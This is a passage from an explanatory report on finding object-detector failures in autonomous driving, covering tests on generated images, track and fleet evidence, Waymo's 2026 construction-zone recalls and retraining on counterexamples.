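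Gannamaneni and colleagues gave CLIP only the cut-out pedestrians, so its labels describe the person, not the street. Their method can find systematic errors, but it would need columns for the surroundings to find contextual failures. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of table, with a row for each object, to explain when two detectors disagree.

On real photographs, all these methods find correlations. If a detector often misses orange cars, the colour may not be the cause, because the orange cars in the dataset may be mostly vans or mostly parked in one city. An image generator can help test this by producing versions of a scene that differ in the car's colour, although it may change other details too.

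## Testing detectors on images made by generative models

Suppose an engineer wants to test a detector on cars in 10 colours, against 10 backgrounds, from 12 angles, at 5 sizes and of 8 types. That gives 10 × 10 × 12 × 5 × 8 = 48,000 combinations. If the engineer had 10,000 photographs of one car each, and every combination were equally likely, about 81 per cent of the combinations would have no photograph. Real photographs are much less evenly spread, because silver saloons in cities are more common than purple vans on beaches. The engineer would also need several photographs of each combination to rule out chance misses, and ten of each would mean finding and labelling 480,000 photographs.

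A game engine can render many of these combinations, but someone first has to build a 3D model of every car and place. An image generator needs only a description, called a prompt. Most generators used for this are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so one prompt with 16 seeds gives 16 different pictures of the same kind of scene.

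The prompt has to name the rare combination of object and setting being tested, because image generators also produce common scenes more often. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, compared prompts using 100 combinations of colour, background and car type. When they generated 40,000 images with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "an image of a car", the rarest combination made up less than 1 in 10,000 of the images. When their prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 1 in 200.

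### Searching combinations of words

Metzen and colleagues' method, PromptAttack, creates prompts by filling the gaps in a sentence that describes a vehicle. In their main experiment, every prompt asked for a minivan and varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible prompts. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of three values from different features, such as "orange", "snowy" and "forest", appeared at least once. This requires at least 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 prompts, the product of the lengths of the three longest lists of values.

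The researchers generated 16 images for each prompt and ran five image classifiers on them. For each wrong class, such as "pickup" or "snowplow", they ranked the prompts by the median score a classifier gave that class. The median keeps a few badly drawn images from determining the ranking.

One of the top prompts described the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older classifier, labelled 25 per cent of the resulting images "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, mislabelled 1 per cent this way. ICCV Daily (2023), a conference newsletter, reports 99 per cent accuracy for ConvNeXt-B on these images.

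A third classifier, ViT-B/16, consistently recognised the minivan when Metzen and colleagues changed only one feature of a neutral rear view. When they made all the changes together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 images "snowplow", an error that a test varying one feature at a time would have missed. They suggest that snowploughs are more often orange than minivans and more often stand in front of snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plough that would distinguish them.

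All five networks were classifiers, so the result shows that a rare configuration can mislead an image network, but not how often a detector would miss or mislabel the minivan.

### Building a scene in steps

Prompts are a poor way to control geometry. When Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, asked Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background, the angle varied from image to image, and one image mixed up the colours of the car and the background. Their alternative, SCROD, uses a separate step for each feature:

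1. Segment: a network cuts a car out of a real photograph taken from the side.
2. Recolour: a generator draws a new car along the edges of the old one, in the chosen colour.
3. Rotate: another network predicts what the car would look like from a different angle, and an upscaler sharpens the result.
4. Scale: a program shrinks the car and moves it to its place in the image.
5. Paint the background: a program fills the rest with a plain colour, or a generator paints a scene from a prompt such as "sports car is driving on snowy street".

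With a painted background, the steps take about 50 seconds per image on one data-centre GPU. Making one image of each of the 48,000 combinations would take 28 days. Reusing each recoloured and rotated car for every size and background would cut that to a little over three days.

In the painting step, the generator at first tended to extend the car beyond its outline, turning it into a larger vehicle. Boreiko and colleagues reduced this problem by training the generator further on 19,721 everyday photographs and driving scenes.

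The first tests used plain backgrounds, which give a detector no cues about the place. The table shows the error rates for five selected combinations, over 16 seeds. Where a row leaves out a feature, the rate is an average over that feature's values.

| Generated car | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car at −90°, blue background | 98% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 83% |
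| Sports car at −50°, reduced sixfold, grey background | 70% | 50% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car at 0°, reduced twofold, grey background | 94% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pink Smart car at −90°, reduced twofold | 100% | 100% | 55% | 19% | 38% |
| Saloon at 0°, reduced sixfold, blue background | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all combinations | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

In the second row, Faster R-CNN failed on every image, usually giving the label "airplane", while YOLOv5x6 made no errors. The error disappeared in an example where the car was reduced fourfold instead of sixfold and the background was black instead of grey. Because both changed at once, it is unclear whether the size or the background mattered.

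Boreiko and colleagues argue that an error confined mainly to one detector cannot come from the generated images. That argument does not apply to the first row, where all five detectors failed on at least 83 per cent of the images, with labels as varied as "mouse", "kite" and "giraffe". Those failures may come from the generated images, because a car turned by 90 degrees from its side view faces directly towards or away from the camera, and the rotation network has to generate that view from a picture that barely shows it.

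In images with painted backgrounds, FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a "bus" in all 16 images. When the SUV was larger, FCOS labelled it correctly in 13 of 16. FCOS also labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street as a "suitcase" in all 16 images, but labelled it correctly in all 16 when the car was turned another 10 degrees. Faster R-CNN made no errors on the original 16 images of either car.

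Size, angle and colour are properties of the car itself, so most of these errors are systematic but not contextual. Each scene also contains only one car, so none of the errors can depend on a neighbouring object.

### Two cars on a road

Boreiko and the same two colleagues removed that limit in 2024 with BEV2EGO, which they introduced in their paper on controlled scene generation. The program places cars on an overhead map of a crossroads, then calculates where each would appear in the camera's image and from which angle the camera would see it. It gives the generator the outline of the road as well as the cars, because SCROD's generated scenes could show a car driving on trees or on the sea.

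They generated 1,200 scenes with two cars close together and made nine images of each, or 10,800 in all. For an image $j$, let $p_j$ be the highest probability of "car" that the detector gives to any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. The score for a scene is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \bigl(1 - \text{median}(p_1, \dots, p_9)\bigr)$$

A score of 0 is perfect. The full version, the Mean Median Score, averages this score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The table uses the threshold of 0.5 and compares the results with average precision on COCO, for which higher is better.

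| Detector | Average precision on COCO | Score, all cars | Score, sports cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| RT-DETR-l (a transformer) | 52.4 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 57.0 |

YOLOv5x6 had the highest average precision of the five detectors but came third on the generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a reason to test detectors on their weakest groups of images as well as on average. However, the score depends on the probabilities a detector reports, so a detector that generally reports lower probabilities scores worse even if it misses no more cars. For example, a detector that finds a car in all nine images with a probability of 0.6 scores 40, although a threshold of 0.5 would count all nine as detections.

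The two studies also rank the same detectors differently. On SCROD's plain backgrounds, YOLOv5x6 had an average error rate of 7 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Faster R-CNN. On BEV2EGO's scenes, Faster R-CNN did much better than YOLOv5x6. The studies used different scenes and scoring, so neither result shows which detector is safer.

No colour was worst for every type of car. In scores averaged over ten networks, orange was worst among SUVs (28.9) but close to average among coupés (21.9), while black was worst among sports cars (39.8). These are the colours of the car to be detected, whereas in the crash with the cones the orange car was the background.

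Scores also varied with the background. Coupés scored 27.8 on motorways and 17.9 on snowy streets, but saloons did worst on beaches. The program drew the cars at random for each background, so differences between the cars probably don't explain this. The generator may render some backgrounds less convincingly than others.

### Backgrounds chosen to cause failures

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, came closer to a test for contextual failures. They cut out a vehicle, kept its pixels unchanged and had Stable Diffusion repaint everything else, with prompts for conditions such as fog, snow, glare and night. They also steered the generator towards pictures that the detector would get wrong. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the detector's error, each step shifts the noise in the direction that increases the error:

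$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Of the generated images, 6.58 per cent caused a failure: the detector missed the vehicle, mislabelled it or reported objects that were not there.

That figure measures how often a deliberate search succeeded, not how often the detector fails in ordinary fog or snow. The steering also makes the method similar to crafting an adversarial input, because it may add subtle patterns that no real street would produce. Zarei and colleagues found that the images that caused failures were about as similar to the original photograph as the other generated images were, which makes gross distortion unlikely but does not rule out subtle patterns.

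They also turned failing images into short videos, and the failures persisted across frames. The video generator uses the failing image as the first frame and keeps later frames consistent with it, so anything odd in that image would persist too.

### Faults in the generator

A detector can fail on a generated image because the image is wrong. Metzen and colleagues distinguish three cases: the image shows the right kind of object but not the requested combination, it does not show the right kind of object, or it looks like nothing in the real world. In the second case, if the requested object was a minivan, a classifier is right not to label the object a minivan, but the test counts this as an error.

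Their own images contain examples of the first case. Many of the "rear views" that VGG16 took for snowploughs were partly side views, and pictures meant to have people in the background often had none. Newer generators are not necessarily better. They recovered errors they had planted in a classifier much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two later versions, because the later versions let the car's colour leak into the background.

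The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that diffusion models sometimes ignore requested details, such as the colour of clothing, and do worse on cases under-represented in their training data. An orange car behind traffic cones may be rare in a generator's training images for the same reason that it is rare in a detector's, so the generator may also handle it poorly.

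PromptAttack, SCROD and BEV2EGO all repeat each scene with many seeds. This precaution rules out accidents that affect one or two pictures, but not a flaw that the generator produces every time, such as a badly drawn front view. In SCROD's tests with painted backgrounds, the car came from a single seed, so a flaw in that car would appear in all 16 images.

Testing several networks on the same images gives stronger evidence than testing one. If ConvNeXt-B recognises 99 per cent of the minivans, most of the pictures must look like minivans, and VGG16's errors must have another cause. But that cause may be an artefact left by the generator that doesn't affect ConvNeXt-B, in which case VGG16 would not make the same errors on a real road.

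People can check some of the generated images by eye, but according to ICCV Daily, nobody could screen thousands by hand, and PromptAttack's minivan experiment produced 19,680. Checking only the worst-ranked groups is much easier, since each has 16 images. Mütze and colleagues, however, went through the 3,580 street scenes with painted objects in one of their sets and removed 41 where the painting had failed. A person can spot a missing object this way, but not a faint pattern that only a network responds to.

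The best way to check an error found on generated images is to test the network on real photographs of the same kind of scene. Metzen and colleagues searched a large collection of web images for orange minivans in snowy forests and kept 16 that matched. VGG16 labelled 8 of them "snowplow", so it makes the error on real photographs too. ConvNeXt-B, which had hardly ever made the error on generated images, made it on 6 of the 16. With so few images, its true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 65 per cent, but even 15 per cent is far above the roughly 1 per cent seen on generated images. The tests on generated images therefore revealed a real weakness in VGG16 but missed the same weakness in ConvNeXt-B.

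Mütze and colleagues compared real objects on the road with objects that a generative model painted into the same scenes. Grounding DINO, prompted with "object", missed 14 per cent of the real objects and 16 per cent of the painted ones. YOLO-World, prompted with "object on the street", missed 26 per cent of the real objects and 49 per cent of the painted ones. Faster R-CNN missed 79 per cent of the real objects but only 38 per cent of the painted ones. The objects also differed, so these gaps do not measure the effect of realism alone, but they show that estimating a detector's real miss rate from generated images is risky.

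For BEV2EGO, no set of real photographs matches the generated scenes, so Boreiko and colleagues cut real cars out of photographs and slid one in front of another, making 600 images on six backgrounds. They checked whether the degree of overlap affected the detectors similarly in these composites and in the generated images, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.91 for the five detectors in the table, but 0.66 across all ten networks.

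Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five items lowers the correlation to 0.9, so 0.91 is close agreement. However, the comparison covered only side views and overlap. It did not test whether a detector that labels a sports car "boat" on a generated snowy street would give it the same label on a real one. The comparison images were also composites of real cars in arrangements that no camera had recorded.

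*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) describes a more direct check for one feature, low light. The researchers darkened brighter images to match a set of real dark ones and added simulated camera sensor noise. A person detector performed similarly on both sets, but its results differed clearly under a stricter measure, so even a careful simulation of sensor noise may not be equivalent to real data for every purpose. Because this method alters real recordings instead of inventing new scenes, a matching real set is much easier to find.

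Generated images can also be too easy. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on images from the generator Qwen correctly classified 97.9 per cent of new Qwen images but only 9.9 per cent of real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs correctly classified 73.0 per cent of the real test images. The researchers suggest that classes are easier to tell apart in generated images. Detectors under test are usually trained on real images, so the effect on them may be smaller, but a detector that passes a test on generated images could still fail on the street.

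More recent tests give the generator a layout to follow. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) tests the detector YOLOv8 on road scenes that Stable Diffusion generates from maps taken from the KITTI driving dataset. Each map marks the type of object or surface in each part of the image, so the tester has more control over where objects appear than with a text prompt.

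### Driving world models

Driving world models generate video of a drive instead of single images, and some respond to the car's own movements. Video matters because a contextual failure usually has to last for several frames to cause a crash.

Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces both camera and lidar data. The company claims that the model can create situations its fleet has never observed, because it builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. The trade site Martechvibe noted that the announcement contained no benchmark comparisons or independent validation. Outsiders also can't infer from Waymo's claim how often its detectors fail in the generated scenes.

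Nvidia's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) describes a set of video generators adapted to driving, which the company released with a synthetic dataset. The paper reports that training detectors on the generated data improves their perception, especially in difficult scenes, but this result doesn't show whether the data can help find detectors' failures.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents examples of rare scenes in seven synchronised camera views, including a horse in city traffic and a night drive on a snow-covered road. The examples show what the model can generate, but the paper gives no detector's error rate on them. *M4World* (2026) measures a detector on a rare object, a lorry carrying trees. After training on generated clips, the detector found more of the 99 labelled lorries in the test set and did no worse on ordinary scenes. This is again evidence about training, and it covers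 only one kind of object.

To use such videos as tests, engineers also need to know where every object is. A conventional simulator supplies the correct bounding boxes, but a world model that adds a horse from a text prompt does not. A person or another network then has to draw them, and that network may make the same mistakes as the detector under test. Models that take each object's position as an input avoid some of this work, but someone still has to check that the horse appeared in the right place.

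## Evidence from test tracks and public roads

A failure in a synthetic scene matters for safety only if something similar can happen to a real car. The most direct check is to find a scene that causes a failure in simulation, recreate it with a real vehicle and see whether the vehicle fails too. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes such a check, using Scenic and VerifAI on the right-turn scenario that Seshia later presented in his talk.

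### A hesitating pedestrian

The researchers worked at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California, and built a digital copy of part of it from lidar scans and photographs. Their car was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, the January 2019 version of Baidu's driving system. The car carried three cameras, but Apollo used the lidar to detect obstacles.

In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second, stops partway and walks on. The search could vary how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated runs, or roughly 26, broke this rule.

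Fremont and colleagues took seven of the simulated cases to the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road on a platform. They passed over some failing cases with long waits because the equipment could not easily reproduce them. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half for about 25 runs, which explains why the numbers are small:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
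|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe (62.5 per cent), and 14 of the 15 runs of safe cases were safe (93.3 per cent). With only eight runs, the true figure for the unsafe cases could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent, even if we treat repeated runs of one case as independent. The difference between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight less than 1 per cent of the time.

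One of the six was a collision. The others varied in seriousness, partly because the rule uses the distance from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper and 0.95 metres from the side. The rule is therefore broken when a pedestrian is within 0.4 metres of the front bumper or within 1.55 metres of the side.

Individual runs matched their simulations poorly. In one case, the minimum distance between the car and the pedestrian was 4.78 metres in simulation, but 3.40 metres in one real run and 14.38 metres in another. In a different case, it was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in the first track run.

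Some of this came from the equipment, since a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended and its timing varied. To remove that effect, Fremont and colleagues took the timings recorded in four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is roughly the worst mismatch in position or timing, with a metre and a second counting equally. The distance between the track and the simulations averaged 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. They conclude that their simulator was good enough for suggesting track tests but not for guaranteeing anything about the real car.

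### Why the real car failed

The researchers replayed each unsafe run to see what Apollo had detected, predicted and planned. They blamed planning for four of the six runs, in which Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attributed only the collision to perception, as Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

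The collision shows that a lapse in detection can lead a real car to hit something, but it is weak evidence of a contextual failure. The same dummy crossed at the same junction in three more runs of the case, and the researchers did not blame perception in any of them. Something that changed from run to run, such as the car's exact position, probably caused the lapse. This case also has no equivalent of the car's colour in the cone scenario, because lidar measures distance and the strength of the reflection, not colour.

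Fremont and colleagues also compare only the outcomes of the simulated and track runs. They list causes only for the track runs, so a case that was unsafe in both may have failed for different reasons. To show that a contextual failure carries over from simulation to the track, researchers would have to compare the detector's boxes and scores in matching scenes, and then change the surroundings in both.

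### Missed objects in fleet recordings

A track test covers only scenes that someone already suspects will cause failures. A fleet's daily recordings also contain scenes nobody thought of, but the objects in them aren't labeled, so there is nothing to compare the detector's boxes with. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for labels by looking for places where a detector's results contradict each other.

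One kind of contradiction is between the detector and a tracker, which follows a patch of the image from frame to frame by its appearance, without having to recognise what the patch shows. Suppose the detector finds a car in ten frames in a row. If the tracker can still follow the car in the eleventh frame, but no box from the detector overlaps the tracked box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the program records a suspected miss.

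The other appears between two cameras mounted side by side. The same object sits at slightly different places in the two images, and the shift in pixels is

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $Z$ is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 0.5 metres apart, a car 14 metres away shifts by 25 pixels. The program estimates the shift by matching the two images, moves each box from the right image by that amount and checks whether the detector found the same car in the left one.

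Many suspected misses are not real. The tracker may have drifted onto the road, or the box from the other camera may itself have been a false alarm. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to separate real misses from false ones, using features such as the suspected box's position, size and overlap with other boxes. They trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on real recordings from KITTI, looking only for cars.

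For the best of their three detectors, the average precision was 0.94 for suspicions from tracking and 0.88 for those from the second camera. Accepting every suspicion gave 0.87 and 0.81. These scores measure how well the program sorts the suspicions raised, not what share of all missed cars it finds. When the researchers added the cars the program had found to the detector's output, the F1 score rose from 84.0 to 87.5 per cent. For another detector, Faster R-CNN, it rose only from 80.2 to 81.0 per cent.

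The two methods complement each other. On KITTI, the program reported 1,335 misses using tracking and 1,509 using the second camera, but only 493 appeared in both lists.

Mapping suspected misses gives a first hint of which surroundings cause detectors to fail. In recordings from Oxford, several junctions had about twice as many errors per frame as others that looked similar. This may reflect systematic errors tied to a place, but a junction with more cars would also produce more errors per frame. Checking this would require dividing the errors by the number of cars.

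Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that their program cannot find an object that the detector never detects, which is a serious gap for contextual failures. If an orange car behind some cones makes the detector miss them in every frame and in both images, the results agree and the program reports no error. Lidar might still register the cones, but this study used only cameras.

Later work goes beyond comparing two cameras. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) presents a framework meant to identify which part of a perception system is faulty while the car is driving. It covers the whole system, including several sensors and a mix of neural networks and older methods.

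Only some disagreements are dangerous. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes a monitor that takes a reported fault, generates plausible alternative scenes, gives each a probability and estimates the risk to the self-driving car. A vehicle that the detector may have missed behind a crash barrier would add little risk, while one it may have missed in the lane ahead would add a lot. The method requires the true scene to be among those generated, so it offers no protection against missed traffic cones if no generated scene includes cones in that location.

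### Waymo's construction-zone recall

On public roads, the best-documented failures involving cones are Waymo's. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The recall was a software update to cars that Waymo owns and operates. Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

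The form covers 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo writes that the cars did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was going on.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. That wording is consistent with at least three different faults.

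| What the software may have done | Layer at fault |
|---|---|
| Returned no boxes for the cones | detection |
| Detected the cones but did not conclude that the lane was closed | interpretation of the scene |
| Recognised the closure but treated another hazard as more urgent | planning |

The cars that drove between cones on a freeway may have failed to detect the cones, or they may have detected them without recognising a construction zone. Only a failure to detect the cones would resemble the missed cones in the 2019 preprint. To recognise a construction zone, the software has to join separate cones into a line and work out which side of it is closed. The cars' path between the cones is consistent with either failure. They may have detected each cone and steered around it, but cones on a freeway often stand more than ten metres apart, so a car that detected none of them could also have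 passed between them.

Elliot Slade was riding along Highway 101 in May, probably in one of the seven cars. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he recalls that the car "went through the cones" and then sped up. He also remembers seeing signs, lights and distant police, but his account doesn't show which of these the software detected either.

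Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, which suggests a systematic error. This is the pattern one would expect if cars with the same software met the same closure and responded in the same way. But the form doesn't include the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, so it can't be used to calculate how often they failed.

The first version of NHTSA's report 26E035, dated 17 June, gave few details of the promised improvements. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and let remote staff help more. Both versions of the report leave the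 field for the cause blank, and the update does not show whether recognition or priorities had failed, because it addressed both.

### More closed lanes in the autumn

The problem continued after the update. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a second filing, from November, that lists at least eight similar events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), three more cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

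California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. One involved three cars in a construction closure near Burlingame, and in the other, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

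Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department dated the incident with the three cars in the construction zone to 5 November, but Infobae reports that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These could be two events, or one event with a mistaken date.

Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed the recall for closed lanes. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

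The counts before and after the June update don't show whether it prevented many such events or hardly any. There were 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and had a larger fleet in the second, and neither count comes with the number of closures the cars passed.

The autumn events provide a little more evidence about the cause. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests a recognition problem more than the June wording did. (Wilkins attributes the phrase to the California department but links it to the federal filing.) However, a car can fail to recognise a closed lane even after detecting every cone along it. The events also involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, which have different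 sensors, so a flaw in one set of cameras is an unlikely explanation. Shared software or shared training data would fit.

### Other unusual scenes and the layers that failed

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly switched her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it did not recognize in time that she was crossing the car's path.

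People and bicycles are common, but a person walking a bicycle across a road away from any crossing is rare. In this case, the system detected the person and bicycle but failed to classify them correctly or predict their path. The planning software then made things worse by delaying braking for a second after the system detected the danger. The board also blamed the safety driver, who was not watching the road. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* notes that the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture" as well.

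Two of Waymo's recalls in 2024 followed collisions with unusual objects in Phoenix. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks pointed in different directions. The cars had detected the pickup, so the error was in its predicted path rather than its bounding box. The failure is still close to a contextual one, because the tow truck in front determined how the pickup would move.

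In May 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over in an alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to the recall filing, the perception system could give such a pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map had no hard edge separating the pole from the road. The software had therefore detected the pole but misjudged it, a perception error that a benchmark for boxes and labels would not count.

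Later filings show cars that noticed a hazard and responded badly:

| Case | What happened | Layer that the description points to |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) | on faster roads, the car could detect the flooding and slow down but not stop | planning |
| School buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) | the car stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | planning |
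| Police directing traffic, The Straits Times | the car followed an officer's directions, then something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed | detection of a hidden person, or memory of the last instruction |

The last case shows that the layers can be hard to separate. No detector can find an officer who is completely hidden, so the fix may be in software that keeps the order to stop in memory. Waymo completed that update on 6 November 2026.

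None of these official descriptions attributes a missed detection to the object's surroundings. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare on the road, because the descriptions record what a car did but only sometimes give the reason.

### Missing detector records

An investigator would need the recorded images, every box the detector considered with its score, and the output of the other sensors to confirm a cause like the orange car. Fremont and colleagues could at least replay what Apollo had detected, but companies seldom publish their detectors' outputs, and Feldman and colleagues ran into this problem with Tesla.

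The public record is also a selective sample. A detector may miss some cones in front of a particular car every day without anyone outside the company hearing of it, because lidar detects them or the car is in another lane. Recall filings leave out such harmless misses and describe defects in the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which a manufacturer can word as broadly as "failing to recognize the construction zone".

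Even a short extract from the logs of the seven Bay Area cars would narrow down the possible causes. If the extract listed the cones at their correct positions a few seconds before each car crossed the line, it would rule out a detection failure. If the cones were missing from the camera's list but present in the lidar's, engineers could test directly for a contextual failure by recolouring the background in the recording.

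## Retraining and other remedies

Once engineers have a set of scenes that a detector gets wrong, the obvious remedy is to train it on more scenes like them. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, turned this into a loop:

1. A sampler picks a scene, and a program draws it together with the correct boxes.
2. The detector runs on the picture. If its precision or recall on that picture is below 0.75, the program keeps the picture and records its features in an error table.
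3. The sampler picks the next scene, if desired from the kinds that recur in the table.
4. When there are enough failures, the engineer adds some to the training set and keeps the rest for testing.
5. The engineer retrains the detector and searches the new version for failures.

Researchers tested retraining on the SqueezeDet detector, using pictures of one to three cars pasted onto road backgrounds. After training on 1,500 random pictures, the detector had a precision of 98.5 per cent and a recall of 98.4 per cent on 750 others. The researchers still collected 1,500 failures with each of four sampling methods, and put 750 into the training set and 750 into a test set. For comparison, they tried ordinary augmentation, in which they cropped, mirrored and blurred half of the original pictures.

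The table gives the results on a test set that mixes failures from all four methods, averaged over five experiments:

| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 pictures | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With 750 failures from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With 750 failures from Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With 750 failures from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |
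| With 250 pictures chosen using the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Cross-entropy sampling hardly improved recall, perhaps because the failures it found resemble one another. The error table made the search for failures more efficient. When the sampler concentrated on the car models and backgrounds that recurred in the table, it found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling.

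The comparison with ordinary augmentation is not entirely fair, because the failures were new pictures, while the cropped pictures were made from existing ones. Adding 750 new random pictures, whether or not the detector failed on them, would have shown how much of the benefit came from using failures rather than just new data. The training and test failures also came from the same 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, so the detector may have learned those particular images.

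Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the loop of collecting failures and retraining. Collecting failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on a fourth after more than 50. Accuracy on the original test set rose slightly. But the best network's precision on the first round's failures rose from 82.0 per cent after one round to 86.5 after two, then fell to 83.8 after three, so later retraining can partly undo earlier gains.

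### The aircraft taxiing system

Fremont and colleagues found, diagnosed and repaired failures in TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft on the ground. Unlike an object detector, its network uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing.

In simulation, the plane started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The original system managed this in only 55 per cent of about 4,000 runs.

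Plots showed three problems. The plane did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway near an intersection that interrupted the painted lines. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated. The researchers suspected the plane's own shadow, which moved across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values, the plane passed every failed case they retried, so the controller was not at fault.

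They then trained new networks on the same number of images as the original:

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
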